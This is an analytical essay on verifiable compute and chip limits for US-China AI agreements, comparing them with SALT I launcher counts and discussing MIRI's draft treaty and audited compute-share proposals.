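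## Counting rules in international AI agreements

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models by name, and Anthropic had to obey. The department has no authority over Chinese laboratories, and the Chinese government would hardly take an American official's word that an American model was safe. Official discretion is therefore much less useful in an agreement between rivals than it was in the American emergency. Although neither side trusts the other's judgement, both might accept a number they can check themselves.

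### What a rival can check

Holding back makes sense for a country only if it is confident enough that its rival is constrained too, as Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues. That confidence depends on the odds of catching a cheat. A government that thinks only of its own advantage will keep a promise if:

chance of detection × loss if detected > chance of escaping × gain from cheating

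If inspectors would detect 80 percent of violations, a penalty just over a quarter of the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. If they would detect 20 percent, the penalty must exceed four times the gain, and one great power can rarely impose that on another. A crude limit that both sides can verify may therefore survive where a better-targeted one, such as a promise to build only aligned models, would collapse.

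The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, finds that the features of compute that attract domestic regulators also make it suitable for international verification. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, discuss how to turn broad aims into "concrete, checkable claims". A statement that a data centre holds 10,000 chips is already concrete and checkable, unlike a statement that a company is acting responsibly.

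Inspectors could check much more than counts if governments let them in. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares AI with banks and nuclear power plants, where inspectors question staff and examine equipment by hand. That seems right, but a government that fears spying will prefer rules that need fewer visits. Counting chips also reveals less than showing a foreign inspector the code that runs on them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns, however, that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, probably won't be enough.

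### Launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same verification problem when they began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969. The Soviet government would not accept foreign inspectors, but both countries had satellites that could photograph the other's territory. A missile silo takes many months to dig and is hard to hide from above. Analysts could also count submarines in the shipyards and work out how many missile tubes each one had. They could not count warheads, because several fit under the nose cone of one missile.

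Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting agreements, known as SALT I, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (the silos, pads and submarine tubes that missiles are fired from) for five years.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
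| Launchers on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach the submarine ceilings. Each would check the other by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for satellites and other remote sensing, and promised not to interfere with the other side's monitoring.

The Interim Agreement set no limit on warheads. In 1970, the United States had started to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). The negotiators discussed a ban on MIRVs, but neither government accepted the other's terms. The American version required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version allowed flight tests to continue, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up.

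By 1975, 550 of America's land-based launchers held the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads, and the other 504 held missiles with one:

(504 × 1) + (550 × 3) = 2,154 warheads on 1,054 launchers

The number of launchers was the same as in 1972, but they held about twice as many warheads as they would have with one each. The increase at sea was larger, since 496 American submarine tubes eventually held Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s. According to figures the two governments exchanged in June 1979, 1,046 American and 752 Soviet launchers held missiles with MIRVs. Between 1972 and 1979, American estimates of all strategic warheads, including those on bombers, rose from roughly 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union.

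The American MIRV programme was older than the freeze on launchers, so the freeze didn't start this race. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and kept building them after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had removed most of that reason. But limiting launchers gave both sides a motive to put more warheads on each missile. The negotiators knew that launchers were a poor proxy for destructive power and used them because they could agree on nothing better.

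The published count also affected how Americans saw the nuclear balance. Senator Henry Jackson objected that the agreement let the Soviet Union keep more launchers, and Congress asked that future treaties not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. The United States had more than twice as many warheads in 1972, but the agreement didn't count warheads.

SALT I still achieved a good deal. The Soviet Union had been adding more than 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, and the freeze ended that growth. By 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398 of these launchers, because it had retired old silos to make room for submarine missiles. Neither country interfered with the other's satellites, and a standing commission dealt with complaints. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years.

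Later treaties also improved the count, though it took 19 years to move from counting launchers to roughly counting warheads. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but the US Senate never ratified, counted every missile of a type that had been tested with several warheads as carrying several. It used this rule because satellites couldn't see inside a nose cone, but each side could observe the other's test flights. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads and let inspectors examine missiles on site, but it counted some bombers as one warhead each, however many bombs they could carry.

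AI chips resemble launchers in this respect. They are large investments that outsiders can find and count, but better algorithms, which nobody can photograph, let each chip do more.

### A draft treaty with chip limits

Several groups have written AI agreements in advance so that governments could adopt them if a crisis changed their minds. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt that borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely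 be catastrophic.

| What the draft counts | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train a model | 10²² | Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run |
| Operations used to train an existing model further | 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Operations used to train a new model | 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | The cluster must be in a monitored facility |

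The upper compute limit for new models is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the limit, so it would have been illegal.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Running 16 of them at top speed, someone who wanted to reach 10²⁴ operations outside the monitored facilities would need:

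10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

At 40 percent of peak speed, which is typical of training, it would take five years. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would break the rule by accident.

Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The coalition would also monitor the factories that make the chips.

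Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They call compute "an available proxy" and acknowledge that it is crude. The draft assumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This makes the limits strict rules in Schauer's sense, although the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

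They also argue that numerical caps prevent quarrels over wording. One of their examples is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Its history is less encouraging than they suggest, because a cap settles arguments only if both sides agree on the measurements. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from the shaking of the ground, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations that many seismologists doubted. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

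A limit on compute also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate:

16 → 5.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 → 0.2 H100-equivalents after four years

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer computers. On that estimate, inspectors would have to start monitoring home computers in roughly four years, which the paper considers both wrong and impractical.

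They therefore propose to restrict research too. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady improvement. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of compute. A completely different kind of AI might need few chips. The draft covers training methods that would "significantly increase" general capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute they need. Deciding which methods meet those descriptions requires judgement, and the checks are mostly interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The researchers think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Even so, a suspicious government would find limits on research much harder to verify than a register of chips.

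The draft also relies on inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. They would read the code and data and could refuse permission. The number of operations determines which runs need approval, and two rival governments then decide whether to give it. China could block an American medical model, or the United States a Chinese one, without having to show that it was dangerous.

### Four ways to slow development

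In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 5 August, sets out four options from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a government that wants to move quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues spent most of a week on the options. They wrote them for American companies but think they are promising for international agreements too.

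| Option | What auditors would check | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Share of compute serving outside customers | Up to 100% |
| Minimum shares | Shares serving customers and going to published safety work | 70% and 25% |
| Older models for AI research | Time since the model finished training | At least 9 months |
| Risk ceiling | Assessors' estimate of the risk | Below 1% existential risk a month |

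A government would start with the simplest option and move to better ones as it learned to run them, using only one of the two middle options. This sequence resembles the progression from SALT I to START I. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could already impose such limits with little setup time, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

Under the second option, auditors check whether the company has published the code and results from the 25 percent share, with limited exceptions, so they don't have to decide whether the work really is safety research. A company has little reason to publish methods that would help its competitors, so it will probably do its best capabilities research with the remaining 5 percent of the compute. The drawback is that some useful safety research may be dangerous to publish.

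Lifland and colleagues call the first three options imperfect proxies for risk, and think the fourth would be ideal if regulators ran it well. It would let a company advance if it could show that doing so was safe. But the risk estimates would be subjective, and the group worries about what a malicious or incompetent government might do with them. That worry seems even stronger when the assessor works for a rival state. The number 1 percent is also less cautious than it looks, because a company at the limit all year would run a risk of about 11 percent:

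1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11

An American limit could slow China somewhat even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. How much it would help depends on how far Chinese progress relies on American work, and the limit wouldn't replace an agreement for long if China could keep advancing on its own.

### Auditing a share of compute

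Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, developed the idea of compute shares into a plan in November 2026. Companies would publish audited accounts of their computing and then move most of it from capabilities research to customers and safety.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
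| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the restricted share. The second row is there because a company can train a new model on answers its old model gave to customers.

The accounting starts with a log of every job on the company's chips. For a research job, the log records its owner, the chips it used, how long it used them, its code and its datasets. The log also records any other jobs or AI agents it started, so an auditor can trace work back to its source. When someone runs a finished model, the company logs the account, the model and the number of tokens. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store data.

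The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. AI classifiers would do some of the sorting, and people would do the rest. The company also estimates how much hardware is idle, including spare chips, broken machines and new equipment not yet switched on.

Next it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with the conversion rates and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen would add short descriptions of about 30 projects from the non-capabilities group, drawn at random so that projects using more compute are more likely to appear. Suppose a tenth of the compute in that group was really going to capabilities research. If a reader could recognise such a project from its description, 30 draws would include at least one about 96 percent of the time:

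1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

If only a fiftieth was mislabelled, the figure would be about 45 percent.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the account. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm both that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden computing. Arms control needs the second check too, because even a perfect inspection of declared sites won't find weapons kept elsewhere. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks. A company with a hidden cluster could easily break even a rule about the age of models.

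Dean and Larsen claim that their strengthened auditing would have an error of about 6 percent, which would matter more under a tight cap. If the error is 6 points of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it reported. At a cap of 60 percent, the same error would matter much less. Auditing therefore has to improve as the cap tightens. The plan is also new, and Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any detail of it.

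Between countries, a cap set as a share would favour the side with more chips, just as SB 27's cap would favour the largest companies. The weaker country might well refuse to make that advantage permanent. The stronger country would not accept an equal number of chips for each, because it would lose its advantage. Senator Jackson's complaint suggests how that argument might go.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

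Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition".

Westover and Sheffield tried to write such a rule and set three tests for it. First, cutting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, this should still be true if companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is. The third test is similar to asking whether two officials working separately would agree.

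A rule that counted everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be very simple and would pass all three tests, but it would leave companies no room to do safety research or serve customers. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some activities and accept a more complicated definition. If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would drop the exemptions for narrow safety work or narrow product development. This would make the count more reliable, but the rule would no longer protect some of the work it was meant to protect. They also ignore activities that use little compute, arguing that these hardly affect the total.

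An American auditor and an American company could probably settle most borderline cases by talking them through, as bank examiners do, but two rival governments would find this much harder. To check a label, a Chinese inspector would have to read an American company's research code, which is some of what the company most wants to keep from China. If an AI classifier did the first sorting, the two governments would also have to agree on whose model to use.

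A limit on which models may do AI research needs less sorting by purpose than a cap on AI R&D compute, though auditors still have to recognise AI research when they see it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026, posting as elifland and romeo) rates the two approaches about equally, with a slight preference for the compute cap. It describes combining them as ideal, because the cap slows progress at once and the limit on models helps more in the long run.

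### How much time a limit would buy

The best argument for limiting compute is that it doesn't require measuring alignment. A rule that delays the next model reduces the immediate danger even if nobody can tell whether that model will be safe. The case for limits is stronger when tests of alignment are poor, because a government with a reliable test could ban the models that failed it instead.

The usual objection is that better algorithms will erode the limit. They will, but how soon matters a great deal. Suppose a treaty held new training runs to 10²⁴ operations while the largest existing models had used about 10²⁷. If *g* is again the yearly gain in efficiency, the time until a legal run could match those models is:

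years = log(10²⁷ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log(*g*)

This gives about six years if *g* is 3 and three years if *g* is 10. If restrictions on research lowered *g* to 1.5, it would give about 17 years. Real progress would resume sooner than these figures suggest, because developers could improve existing models with smaller amounts of further training. Even so, a limit that becomes ineffective over several years could be well worth having in an emergency.

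It is less certain that the same means can slow *g*. New algorithms come partly from experiments that use compute, so a cap on research compute, unlike a cap on the size of training runs, should also slow the erosion. Lifland warns that if a government delays only the training runs, companies will accumulate better methods. Capabilities could then jump when the government allows training again, and other countries could steal the unused methods. But neither kind of cap would stop an idea that needs only a clever researcher and a few chips. MIRI's ban on research targets that case, but it creates the hardest verification problem in the draft.

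Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting. MIRI wants a halt that could last decades, because it expects alignment to be hard.

Slowing capabilities research may also matter less than how laboratories use their compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model in which a laboratory can take extra compute for safety research from its customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent in one scenario, and from 25 percent to 14 percent in another. The best rule tested that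 also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point in either scenario. This result challenges plans that mainly restrict capabilities research, but the model assumes that safety research reduces the danger and that the laboratory actually does it. A regulator who doubted either assumption would have more reason to slow capabilities research.

An agreement would also have to keep its thresholds up to date. MIRI's draft provides for a full review every three years. In three years, methods would improve 27-fold at the draft's assumed rate. The technical body could lower the thresholds between reviews. In an urgent case, its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless both the United States and China approved it.
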